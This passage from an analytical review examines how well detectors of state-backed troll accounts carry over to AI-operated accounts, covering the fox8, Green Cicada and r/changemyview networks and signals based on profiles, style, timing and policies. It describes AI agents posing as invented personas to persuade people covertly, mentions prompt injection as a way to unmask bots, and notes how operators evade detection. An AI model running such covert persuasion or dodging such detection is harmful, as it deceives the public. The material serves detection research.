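The Chinese result is close to failure. Trolls make up only 3.3% of that dataset, so a model that called every account legitimate would score about 49. Minici and colleagues report that adding 0.1% of the test country's training data lifts the average to 82.7. That percentage is hard to take literally, because the Russian dataset has only 666 accounts, 60% of them for training, and 0.1% of those is less than one account.

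The newest results, from November 2026, cover several steps of the ladder in one experiment. Tian and Rizoiu trained on 12 campaigns from Twitter's archive and held out eight. The ordinary accounts in their data resemble the trolls in topic and volume of activity, and the test sets contain equal numbers of each. The scores are again macro-F1, but on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | New accounts, known campaigns | Known operator, later period | New operator | New operator, later period |
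|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on account behaviour | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Text model (BERT) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Tian and Rizoiu's model, one training campaign | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| The same, 12 training campaigns | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Network of similar accounts | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| The same 12 campaigns plus simulated adaptive trolls | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

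On a balanced test set, a coin toss scores about 0.50 and a model that gives every account the same label scores 0.33. The random forest therefore loses nearly all its ability to tell troll accounts from ordinary ones when tested on a new operator, and it was probably putting most accounts into one class. This casts some doubt on the 94% result, which also came from a random forest that judged accounts one at a time. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the features and scoring differ. But the ordinary accounts differ too, and a model that had learned to tell Twitter's archive from a random feed would lose that advantage in this test.

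IOHunter's score of 0.79 on new operators nearly matches the average its developers found with different splits of the data, which makes it more believable. But it still rests on few operators. Of the eight held-out campaigns, only the Saudi one and the joint one from Ghana and Nigeria come from countries absent from the training data, and together they have 103 accounts. Counting Russian military intelligence, the GRU, as a separate operator from the IRA adds 70 accounts. The paper's margins of error measure variation between training runs, not how much the score would change with another set of operators.

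The GRU accounts are also the clearest case of a campaign without the usual traits. Tian and Rizoiu set the threshold of the model trained on 12 campaigns so that it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary accounts. At that threshold, it caught 90% of the IRA's 2018 accounts, which belonged to a training campaign, but 42% of the GRU's. The GRU accounts sent 87% of their tweets through Twitter's own website, only 14% of the tweets were retweets, and the most popular ones were original reports. Tian and Rizoiu also measured the distance between groups using the emotion, type and timing of their posts. Across 18 pairs of groups, detectors tended to transfer less well between more distant groups (a rank correlation of −0.58), yet the GRU was the group closest to the IRA. Measuring distance may help decide what to test first, but a detector can still transfer poorly between groups that are close.

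Detectors also perform worse as their training data ages. The model without simulated trolls scored 0.74 on 2021 data when trained on everything through 2020, and 0.55 when the researchers withheld 2020. Withholding a year also shrinks the training set, so age may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that trolls have traits that persist when their tactics change.

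Some researchers try to keep campaign-specific clues out of the model from the start. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023), in *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, compute a ratio for each web domain that accounts link to:

γ = the domain's share of links in the campaign / its share of links among ordinary users

A domain that accounts for 2% of the campaign's links and 0.01% of everyone else's has a ratio of 200. Domains with a ratio above a chosen cap are removed from the data, so the model has to rely on sites that ordinary people also share. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) goes further by using no labelled campaigns and looking for accounts with unusual timing and language. The paper criticises other unsupervised methods for assuming coordination that may not exist, but its own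 reason for expecting unusual timing is that these accounts coordinate.

### Matched controls and the dispute over coordination between states

Seckin and colleagues matched ordinary accounts to trolls by hashtag, which makes it harder for a detector to score well on topic alone, but the match is loose. In the median campaign, the controls cover only 31% of the trolls' hashtags and 44% of their dates, and each control account has a much shorter record than a typical troll. A detector could use these differences to tell the two groups apart. IOHunter's data come from this collection, and since the differences have the same origin in every country, testing on a held-out country would not reveal that a model relied on them.

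Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, studied 84,262 accounts from 23 operations and reported deliberate, strategic interaction among thirteen states. If they are right, testing a detector on a country left out of its training data is a less independent test than it appears, because that country's trolls may have been working with trolls in the training data.

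Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked the claim against the hashtag-matched controls. For retweets and replies, they gave each account *i* a suspicion score towards another country *c*:

score = (S_ic / S_i) × (S_ic / P_c)

S_ic is the number of times the account retweeted or replied to that country's trolls, S_i is its total number of retweets or replies, and P_c is the number of original posts by those trolls. If an account makes 100 retweets, and 10 are of a country's trolls who wrote 50 original posts, its score is 10/100 × 10/50, or 0.02. The researchers computed the same score for control accounts and tested whether the trolls' scores were higher. They ran similar tests on shared links, hashtags, retweets and wording.

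None of the 197 tests was significant. The accounts linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed close to those linked to Qatar in the raw totals, but the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. The apparent closeness could also reflect opponents replying to each other rather than coordination, since Twitter attributed much of the Egyptian and Emirati activity to an operation that targeted Qatar, according to Wang and colleagues.

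Pantè and colleagues show that the evidence for widespread cooperation between states looks much like ordinary users discussing the same topics, so joint planning is an unlikely reason for detectors to transfer between countries. Because their test compares whole groups, it could miss a few dozen accounts from different states working together.

### Why unrelated campaigns look alike

Something else must explain the transfer that remains. *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017) says that researchers looking for a general method fail to explain why very different botnets should share any features. Troll campaigns might share features for several reasons, which lead to different predictions about accounts run by AI.

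Disclosed campaigns may resemble each other because of how platforms select them. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* points out that Twitter and Reddit did not publish the methods they used to identify trolls. If investigators look for certain signs, every disclosed campaign will show them. Researchers then filter the campaigns further. Tian and Rizoiu kept only those with at least 60% English posts. Ezzeddine and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, looked for state-linked accounts in the discussion of the 2020 US election and found mostly Iranian, Cuban and Ugandan operations, with 90% of the tweets in English. Selection probably doesn't explain all of the resemblance, because the random forest failed on new operators from the same archive. We could learn nothing about AI-run accounts in general from traits that come from selection. But if platforms found AI-run accounts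 by the old signs and published only those accounts, a later test could give misleading results.

Campaigns may also resemble each other because they share suppliers. A contractor such as Smaat, the marketing company behind the Saudi network, can bring the same habits to several clients, and the Egyptian and Emirati accounts show that one operation can span two countries. These habits would carry over to AI-operated accounts only if their operators hired the same firms or used the same tools. If AI operators all adopted the same agent software instead, their accounts might closely resemble each other but have little in common with any human-run campaign in the archive.

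Signs that an account was bought would carry over more directly. AI agents need accounts just as human trolls do, and an account bought from a dealer comes with an age, followers and perhaps years of old posts. Seckin and colleagues note that the archive holds an account's whole timeline, including posts from before a campaign took it over. But dealers also sell to spammers and fraudsters, so a detector that relied on these traits would flag their accounts too. There is also little direct evidence of how many influence campaigns buy accounts.

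The argument for transfer depends mainly on the remaining explanation, the demands of the work, and the results of the held-out tests are mixed. Tian and Rizoiu ran six published detectors on new operators. The four that classify accounts one at a time scored between 0.44 and 0.65, and the two that also compare accounts with each other scored 0.70 and 0.79. This suggests that the resemblance among accounts with one purpose carries over better than the habits of individual trolls. But the researchers' own detector also classifies accounts one at a time, and it had the highest score when its training included simulated trolls, so individual habits can carry over too if the training is varied enough. An operator of AI agents would have the same reason to push one message through many accounts, but nobody has tested whether the agents would leave the same traces. All 20 campaigns in Tian and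 Rizoiu's experiment come from disclosures before March 2021, and the simulated trolls began as copies of accounts in those campaigns.

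## Profile, writing style and posting software as signals

Simulated trolls behave as their designers expect, so they are weak evidence for premise 3, that operators produce AI-run accounts under the same constraints as human-run ones. A few real networks offer better evidence, because a language model wrote at least some of their posts. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) covers 1,140 Twitter accounts, called fox8 after a suspicious news site they promoted. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 X accounts that replied to posts about US elections. The Australian security company CyberCX (2024) found at least 5,000 X accounts that one language-model system almost certainly controlled, and named them Green Cicada. On Reddit, a research team secretly ran 34 accounts in the debating forum r/changemyview.

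Only Green Cicada comes close to the definition of covert AI-operated accounts. The fox8 accounts seem to have followed fixed rules about how often to post, reply or repost, and used ChatGPT only for the wording. On Reddit, people reviewed the comments before posting them. These networks can show what happens to writing style when a model writes the posts, but they are weaker evidence about anything that depends on who makes the decisions.

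### Many weak features

Saeed and colleagues compared trolls with ordinary users on single features, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. It is the largest gap between two groups at any one cut-off:

KS = max |F_troll(x) − F_ordinary(x)|

F(x) is the share of a group's accounts with a value of x or lower. If 60% of trolls and 40% of ordinary users had fewer than 500 followers, and no other cut-off gave a wider gap, KS would be 0.20.

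| Family | Feature | Average troll | Average ordinary user | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Number of tweets | 2,483 | 5,433 | 0.42 |
| Profile | Followers | 2,090 | 1,162 | 0.17 |
| Profile | Length of description | 38.7 | 43.8 | 0.08 |
| Style | Readability score | 52.5 | 40.1 | 0.21 |
| Style | Sentence length | 12.3 | 9.7 | 0.17 |
| Style | Word length | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Style | Function words per other word | 0.065 | 0.084 | 0.11 |
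| Software | Number of applications | 2.50 | 2.26 | 0.11 |
| Software | Share of tweets from well-known applications | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

The table leaves out retweets and mentions, which describe behaviour. Of the features it lists, only the number of tweets separates the groups by much more than 20 percentage points. The detector gets most of its accuracy from combining features, and a combination that identifies human trolls can fail on AI-run accounts even if each feature changes only a little.

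### Where the accounts come from

Profile features alone did nearly as well as the whole 2024 system, so the most important question is whether they also work on AI-operated accounts. Saeed and colleagues give two reasons why they should help detect human-run campaigns. Operators open accounts in batches, so the accounts have similar ages, and the accounts may follow each other to look popular, which raises their follower counts.

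The known AI-run networks obtained their accounts in quite different ways:

| Network | Origin of the accounts | Average followers | Average posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Mostly opened over seven years earlier | 74 | 150 |
| Linvill and Warren's network | Opened as the network grew in 2024 | 24 | about 190 |
| Green Cicada's Australian accounts, 2026 | Stolen from real people | 650 | not reported |

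Most fox8 accounts were far older than ChatGPT and older than the three websites they promoted, which were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023. The operator had probably bought the accounts or previously used them for something else.

The accounts Linvill and Warren studied were new. Each started posting soon after it was created, and the network grew steadily, without the sudden waves of new accounts that a batch detector picks up. Some networks still create accounts in batches, however. The Insider reports on a bot network in the United States with about 80% of its accounts created in September and October 2024, although it is unclear how much of the network was run by AI.

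Stolen accounts are the hardest to detect from profile features. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) reports the return of Green Cicada, with accounts that claimed to be in Australia, the United States or the Philippines. *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026), a digest from the Australian think tank ASPI, puts their number at 130. The news site Crikey reported that all 27 Australian accounts had belonged to real people, and that several posted entirely different material before June 2025. Its average of 650 followers is probably a median, or leaves out the largest accounts, because it also mentions hijacked profiles with up to 68,000 followers, and one account of that size would raise the mean for a group of 27 above 2,500.

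When an account is stolen, a detector that relies on its profile is using information about the victim instead of the new operator. Human-run campaigns steal accounts too. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026) describes hundreds of hijacked Bluesky accounts, many of them belonging to American journalists, academics and filmmakers. Profiles differ more between new, bought and stolen accounts than between human-run and AI-run ones, which makes them a poor sign of whether a human or an AI is operating an account.

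A detector trained on Twitter's archive might still flag fox8 and the 2024 network because their AI-run accounts posted even less than the trolls in the archive. Low tweet counts are a poor signal, though, since a rule against them would also catch many people who rarely post. Follower counts would make the detector less likely to flag the AI-run accounts, because trolls in the archive had more followers than ordinary users, while the accounts in both AI networks had very few.

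Low follower counts can also result from early detection. X announced in 2026 that it had found a Chinese bot farm posting against American data centres. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, none with any engagement, and thought X had probably suspended them before they could gather a following. A classifier trained on such accounts would learn the features of week-old accounts but little about those that survive for a year.

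### Invented people

A human troll who manages dozens of accounts has little time to invent a life for each, so thin or repetitive profile descriptions are a plausible sign of a troll account. An AI model, however, can write a detailed biography in seconds. Meta calls personas generated entirely by AI "full-stack synthetic personas".

Operators haven't always taken advantage of that. Only a minority of the accounts in the network Linvill and Warren described had any biography, though someone had apparently matched many of the banner images to the profile pictures by hand. The fox8 accounts used selfies taken from Instagram and other sites. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) describes two suspected Green Cicada profiles with photographs from Russian websites. Some personas are more elaborate. *Only Skin Deep AI Lifestyle Accounts Influencing Political Discourse* (Fecher, Warren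 and colleagues, 2025) describes accounts posing as models, jewellery sellers and artists to promote a partisan view. Stolen photographs and blank biographies may still help find careless operators, but an operator using AI doesn't have to leave them.

Botometer, an older tool for finding bots, has been tested on accounts of this kind. It uses more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and connections to give the account a score from 0 to 5. When Yang and Menczer ran it on fox8 with a threshold of 2.5, its recall was close to zero. Botometer's developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out, and on bots rather than trolls, so a troll detector could do better. Still, its many features did not help when the accounts looked human on nearly all of them.

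### Style, templates and second languages

The style features are meant to detect troll staff's use of templates and the mistakes they make when writing in a foreign language. Saeed and colleagues link unusual word counts to templates, which let staff produce many similar messages. Ella Murray told Crikey that many earlier Chinese accounts did not survive scrutiny because of grammatical errors, incoherent phrasing or poor translation, and that AI can now deal with all of these.

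It is doubtful how well the published style features measured either effect. The readability score is the Flesch formula:

Reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Longer sentences and longer words both lower the readability score, yet the average troll had longer sentences, longer words and a higher score (meaning easier text) than the average ordinary user. The function-word ratio is also odd. Words like "the", "of" and "she" make up nearly half of ordinary English prose, so the ratio should be somewhere near 1, but it is below 0.1 for both groups.

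The most likely explanation is that these English measures partly reflect which language an account uses. That would make the results a poor guide to AI-run accounts, because a model can write in whatever language its operator's audience reads.

A shared prompt could leave traces much like those of a template. If hundreds of accounts work from the same instructions, their posts may have similar lengths, openings and hashtags, even when no two share a sentence. Features measured on one account at a time would mostly not capture this similarity.

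### Slips

Much cruder signals than writing style exposed the early AI-run accounts. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 such tweets, posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of the accounts and concluded that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or reposting ChatGPT's answers, so the phrase was a poor detector by itself. They found the 1,140 accounts after noticing that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites.

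Among the accounts' recent tweets, 1,205 revealed that a language model had written them, which is roughly 1% of the output at about 150 tweets per account. About 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. Yang and Menczer warn that this does not mean most of the prompts were hateful, since a refusal is more likely than other output to reveal the model. The same bias affects which networks researchers find. An operator who asked only for cheerful posts about cryptocurrency would have triggered fewer refusals and might well have gone unnoticed.

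In the network that Linvill and Warren studied, these slips changed when the operator switched models. In May 2024, one account replied to a senator by introducing itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, which should have ended the refusals. Dolphin's output still sometimes included a note that the post complied with the user's request, or repeated part of the instructions. One note mentioned that the post avoided the subject of Israel, as specified. Someone searching only for OpenAI's standard refusals would have lost track of the network in June, even though its posts still revealed that a language model had written them.

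The network posted more than 130,000 times. Its first post dates from January 2024, although the report's summary gives March as the start. Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any earlier members. The accounts supported Donald Trump and took sides in five Senate races and one House race. They also replied to posts about sport, probably as camouflage.

Slips have become less common in some networks but still occur. CyberCX saw Green Cicada's operators correct errors as they went along, but one account in the 2026 network still asked for "the news event so I can write a relevant Twitter post". UTS describes a more active method, prompt injection, in which a user exposes an account by writing a message that overrides the model's instructions. This works only if the account reads and answers replies. The accounts Linvill and Warren studied never responded to replies, so the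 method would have failed on them.

A leaked instruction is about the best possible evidence that a model wrote a post, and it rarely flags an innocent person once someone has checked the context. But recall depends on how careless the operator is, and a filter for a few known phrases would remove many of the leaks. Leaked instructions are useful for collecting labelled examples, but they cannot support premise 3, because an operator can run accounts with AI without leaking any.

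### Text detectors and short posts

If slips become rare, a detector has to recognise the model's ordinary prose. Yang and Menczer tried OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero on fox8. GPTZero gave nearly every text a probability close to zero of being machine-written, including tweets in which the model had identified itself. OpenAI's classifier also did badly when the researchers joined each account's tweets into one long text, perhaps because the tweets came from separate sessions.

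Scoring each tweet separately and averaging the scores for each account worked better. The 1,140 bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and an equal number of human accounts averaged 48.6. With a threshold of 52.7, F1 reached 0.84.

The published F1 of 0.84 makes the test look better than it is. The human scores varied much more than the bot scores (standard deviations of 9.7 and 2.6). If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 97% of the bots and 34% of the humans lie above the threshold. Those rates give a precision of 74% and match the published F1, so the test probably flagged about a third of the humans. The F1 still looked respectable because half of the accounts were bots.

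For a field trial, Yang and Menczer sampled accounts that had tweeted in one week of May 2023. Only 1,986 of the 3,870 accounts they could still reach had written an original English tweet, so the method could not assess the rest. It flagged 815 of the 1,986, or 41%. The researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that seemed suspicious. Many of the others had written one or two very short tweets, and both "thank you" and "amen" scored above 60.

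These tools date from early 2023. A current detector could be much better, and current models write differently. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) put people's accuracy at spotting AI text at 50% to 52%, barely better than guessing, and call automated detection unreliable for short or deliberately disguised text. This is a position paper that relies on earlier studies for both claims, and its own experiments simulate changes of opinion without testing a detector. It gives some reason to expect that short AI-written posts are still hard to detect, but no error rate for the models and detectors of 2026.

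A more basic reason for the difficulty is that posts are short. Yang and Menczer cite theoretical work which found that machine text can be detected as long as it differs at all from human text, but that detection takes more text as the difference shrinks. A 15-word post contains very little evidence. Pooling an account's posts helps, and pooling a whole network's posts would help more, if someone already knows which accounts belong together.

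It is also hard to tell from known networks whether the trace outlasts a change of prompt. The Clemson researchers found that the Green Cicada accounts of 2026 resembled those of 2024 in phrasing, word counts and use of hashtags. This is weak evidence that the style survived for more than a year, because the researchers linked the two networks partly by these similarities. If the operator had also run a network with a completely different style, nobody would have identified it as Green Cicada.

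### The accounts on r/changemyview

The Reddit experiment offers longer texts and a list of accounts that does not depend on anyone having spotted them. In r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that a University of Zurich team posted there between November 2024 and March 2025. The comments were spread across 1,515 threads and averaged about 45 for each of the 34 accounts.

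Sources disagree about the number of accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed give 34 in their text, but their data contains 33 authors, and heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives 13. The figure of 13 may count only the accounts still visible at the end, because the Zurich researchers said Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 (hidden their posts without notifying them).

The experiment came to light because the researchers revealed it. For four months, their accounts had argued with people who came to the forum to examine arguments closely. Ho (2025) puts the forum's membership at 3.8 million. The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Jaidka and Ahmed write in their abstract that a backlash halted the study, but by their own chronology it was already over.

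Their invented identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, and a language model compared them and chose one. In one version of the experiment, other models first inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. If the reviewers rejected only harmful content, the accounts were close to AI-operated.

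Jaidka and Ahmed used another language model to label the comments' tactics:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Appeal to outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claim to an identity of its own | 42.9% |

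Jaidka and Ahmed call this pattern the agents' "discursive signature", because earlier studies of the same forum had found that most human counter-arguments contain no claim to authority, and that people agree and disagree about equally often. The contrast is large enough to take seriously, but the human figures come from other threads and studies, so differences in topic or labelling could explain some of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed say that agents and people still need to be compared within the same threads.

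The signature may reflect the task more than the model. The comments came from three versions of the system, and the public data does not show which version wrote which comment. Overall, 93.3% of the comments contained disagreement. If each version wrote about a third of them, the rate must have been at least 80% in every version, so this trait probably survived a change of prompt and model. But commenters on the forum are expected to disagree, and a person determined to win arguments there would also cite research and mention personal experience. Premise 2 depends on traits that come from an account's purpose, but a keen human debater can share that purpose, so these traits are poor at telling an AI agent from such a person.

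Length might be a better clue. Half of the comments had between 200 and 256 words, a narrow range for 33 supposedly different people. The median comment had 1,443 characters, well over the 1,000-character minimum for OpenAI's old classifier and far longer than a typical tweet, so text detectors are more likely to work on a forum like this than on X. Jaidka and Ahmed studied rhetoric and did not try to detect the accounts, so their percentages cannot be used to calculate recall or a false positive rate.

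### Posting software and what outsiders can see

The application label on each tweet came from the tool that workers used to post it. A worker who runs many accounts needs a tool to schedule posts and switch between accounts, and Saeed and colleagues suggest that someone may have sold the imitation apps to several states. An AI-run account does not need a tool to save a worker time, but it still needs a way to post. An agent that uses the website like any visitor may leave the website's ordinary label, whereas one that posts through its own program could leave a very unusual one. The label depends on the operator's choice of tool, not on whether AI is involved. Human operators can also do without special tools, as those behind the Russian GRU accounts did.

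The features were also fragile. Saeed and colleagues counted an application as suspicious if its name had extra spaces or only lower-case letters. That rule misses "Twitter for iphons", the second most common imitation on their list with 12,523 tweets, because its only oddity is a misspelling. Even human-run campaigns could escape the rule with a slightly different trick, which may be one reason this family of features did worst on its own.

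Outside researchers have lost access to this label, but X has since added a public location feature that also shows how an account connects. In the 2026 Green Cicada network, many of the supposed Australians appeared to be in Australia, probably because they used VPNs, which hide a user's location. X still listed some of the network's accounts as connected through the "China Android App", and eight had information that pointed directly to China. This helped with attribution, but it would be a bad general test for covert accounts, because students, migrants and travellers may have the same app, and it doesn't show whether a person or a model writes the posts.

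Platforms hold more technical data than they publish, so they may be able to use signals that outsiders have lost. The results on Reddit are compatible with that. According to Administrata's copy of the 404 Media article, filters that Reddit had built against spam shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, a recall of 62%. Nobody outside the company knows whether the filters reacted to software, to new accounts or to something in the comments, or how many ordinary newcomers they hid in the same months.

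## Timing and sequences of actions as signals

Outsiders can no longer see which application sent a post on X, but they can still see when the post appeared and what the account did before and after it. These patterns depend on who runs the account, so they could change completely when an AI agent replaces a person. Premise 3 therefore depends on why human-run accounts show the patterns they do, and whether the same reasons apply to agents.

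### The 24-hour profile

Saeed and colleagues' detector did fairly well using only the hours at which accounts tweet. The usual explanation is that paid staff post during a shift, so their accounts are busy for eight or nine hours and then go quiet, while ordinary people post around their jobs and into the evening.

The 99 Russian accounts that Schneider and colleagues studied on Reddit were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC. This is early morning in the United States, and the researchers infer that the trolls wanted to shape the day's discussions from the start. But it is also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, where the Internet Research Agency had its offices, so the peak could equally reflect the trolls' working hours.

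The two explanations predict different posting times for AI-run accounts. A pattern caused by office hours would disappear once agents replace office staff, but an agent that addresses Americans still gains by posting when they are awake. Most American users post then too, so the part of the timing profile most likely to persist is also the least useful for distinguishing AI-run accounts from ordinary ones.

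The trolls also had more very short and very long gaps between actions. About 25.2% of their gaps were shorter than a minute, compared with 12.8% for ordinary users, and 4.4% were longer than 72 hours, compared with 1.3%. Staff who paste in prepared posts and then leave an account alone for days would produce this pattern, but so would a simple script.

### Agents on a schedule

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives some idea of what timing looks like without shifts. Its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each agent at intervals and prompts it to look at the site and act. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this schedule to separate agents that acted on their own from agents that a person was prompting. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

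CV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Four gaps of 4 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a CV of 1.3. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a CV below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% had a CV above 1, which Li took as a sign of human prompting.

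Regular timing is much stronger evidence that an account is automated than irregular timing is that a human runs it. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that no human is likely to post on the exact minute around the clock for a week, but it also lists ordinary reasons for an agent to act off schedule, such as someone mentioning it, a failed request repeating, or the owner's laptop shutting down. The owner can also change the scheduled interval, which *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as configurable.

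An agent may also wake on time and decide not to post. If it posts at random on a share *p* of its wake-ups, the CV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on a quarter of its wake-ups has a CV of about 0.87 with no human involved. The CV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

*Form Without Function* (2026) reports irregular gaps between actions, with a coefficient of variation of 0.7 or more, for 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of data collection. One of them performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person.

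Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to log their agents in again. A difference in when human-prompted and scheduled agents returned would be some evidence that the method separates them. However, Li reports in one place that the human-prompted agents returned first, and in another that the scheduled agents resumed before human operators did.

Agents also do not necessarily post around the clock. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that none of the 20 most active agents spread its activity evenly over the day, and several kept to windows of two to six hours. These agents were openly AI, so their owners had little reason to disguise the timing. Designers can also deliberately give agents human-like timing, as Allegrini and Spognardi did in a closed research simulation (*BotVerse*, 2026). The 24-hour profile therefore gives premise 3 little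 support.

### From actions to policies

A behavioural policy describes what an account tends to do in each situation. The *state* is what has just happened to the account, the *action* is what it does next, and π(a|s) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. The simplest way to estimate it is by counting:

π(a|s) = times the account took action *a* in state *s* / times it was in state *s*

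Two invented accounts have 100 steps each. In half of the steps, someone has just replied to the account.

| State | Action | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replied | Start a thread | 5 (0.10) | 15 (0.30) |
| Someone replied | Reply to someone | 35 (0.70) | 20 (0.40) |
| Someone replied | Wait | 10 (0.20) | 15 (0.30) |
| Nobody replied | Start a thread | 25 (0.50) | 15 (0.30) |
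| Nobody replied | Reply to someone | 5 (0.10) | 20 (0.40) |
| Nobody replied | Wait | 20 (0.40) | 15 (0.30) |

Both accounts started 30 threads, replied 40 times and waited 30 times, so a detector that only counts actions could not tell them apart. But their policies are quite different. Account A usually replies when someone has replied to it and rarely does otherwise, while account B behaves the same way whether or not someone has replied to it.

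Counting works poorly for short histories because an account may never have been in some of the states. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) fills these gaps by training one model to imitate the account and a second to distinguish the imitation from the real record. Ideally, training continues until the second model does no better than chance, and the first model then supplies the policy.

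Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the account acts to collect rewards, and looks for rewards that would make its recorded actions likely. Many sets of rewards can explain the same actions, so the maximum-entropy version prefers an explanation that leaves behaviour as random as the record allows. In its basic form, the resulting policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′))

where Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over all available actions. An action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The rewards summarise behaviour and do not prove what anyone wanted.

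### Ninety-nine Russian accounts on Reddit

Schneider and colleagues represent each account as a table of 72 probabilities, one for each combination of 12 states and six actions. The states record whether the account is new to a discussion or already part of it, and whether it has just received a reply. The actions are starting a thread, commenting directly on a thread's opening post, waiting, and replying in agreement, in disagreement or neutrally. A language model classifies the replies, so the method uses a little information from the text even though they describe it as behaviour-only.

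Their data cover 12,064 Reddit users and more than 38 million steps from 2015 to 2018. Reddit had linked 944 accounts to the Internet Research Agency, but most had no activity left to retrieve, and 99 remained after the researchers dropped those with fewer than ten interactions. They compared the policies with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent what a text is about. The scores are macro-F1, in per cent:

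| Input to the classifier | First 3 actions | First 50 actions | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from counting | 91.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| Policy from GAIL | 88.9 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Policy from IRL | 88.9 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Text embeddings | 74.2 | 89.7 | 91.2 |

With the full history, the best policy scores 3.7 points higher than the text, a difference of roughly seven accounts in a sample of 198. The gap is far larger after only three actions. Trolls often began by starting several new threads in quick succession, while ordinary users more often began by replying in an existing discussion.

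The troll policies fell into three clusters. Fifty accounts mostly started threads (a median of 84.6% of their actions), and 31 mostly commented on opening posts (72.5%). The other 18 resembled ordinary users, although they started threads much more often (34.4% against 4.9%). Replies to other commenters were rare in all three clusters.

The classifiers consistently missed three accounts, including one whose actions were 77.5% replies and only 4.1% new threads. Schneider and colleagues found no clear sign of a state campaign in the three accounts' posts. These may have been cover accounts, or Reddit may have mislabelled them.

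The researchers also replaced some of the accounts' actions with random ones. The score for counted policies fell from 94.4% to 93.4% with 10% of actions replaced, and to 90.9% with 40% replaced. Random replacement is a reasonable model of missing or faulty data but not of an opponent, who would change only the habits that gave the accounts away.

Every troll in the study worked for one operator, and the tests held out accounts rather than campaigns. The high scores therefore apply only to detecting new accounts in a known campaign, the least demanding form of transfer. Tian and Rizoiu's random forest, which also classified accounts by their behaviour, failed on accounts run by new operators.

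The choice of ordinary accounts may also have helped. They came from 15 forums on subjects such as news, political ideology and human rights, while the trolls posted most often in the forum r/uncen and also used forums about cryptocurrency and funny pictures. The researchers matched the two groups by length of history, not by forum. Forums have different customs about starting threads, so some of the apparent difference between trolls and ordinary users may come from the forums they used.

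### The class balance behind macro-F1

According to the methods of Schneider and colleagues, the 94.9% comes from 25 runs that each matched the trolls one to one with ordinary accounts, not from a search for 99 trolls among 12,064 users. In their results, however, they write that the tests preserve the imbalance between the groups. The discrepancy matters because, with unequal groups, a good score on the larger group can hide a very poor score on the smaller one.

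Across all runs using the first ten actions, policies from GAIL caught 88.8% of the trolls and wrongly flagged 211 of 2,475 ordinary accounts (8.5%). At the same rates, a search of the whole dataset would flag 88 trolls and about 1,020 ordinary accounts.

| | Equal groups | 99 trolls, 11,965 ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
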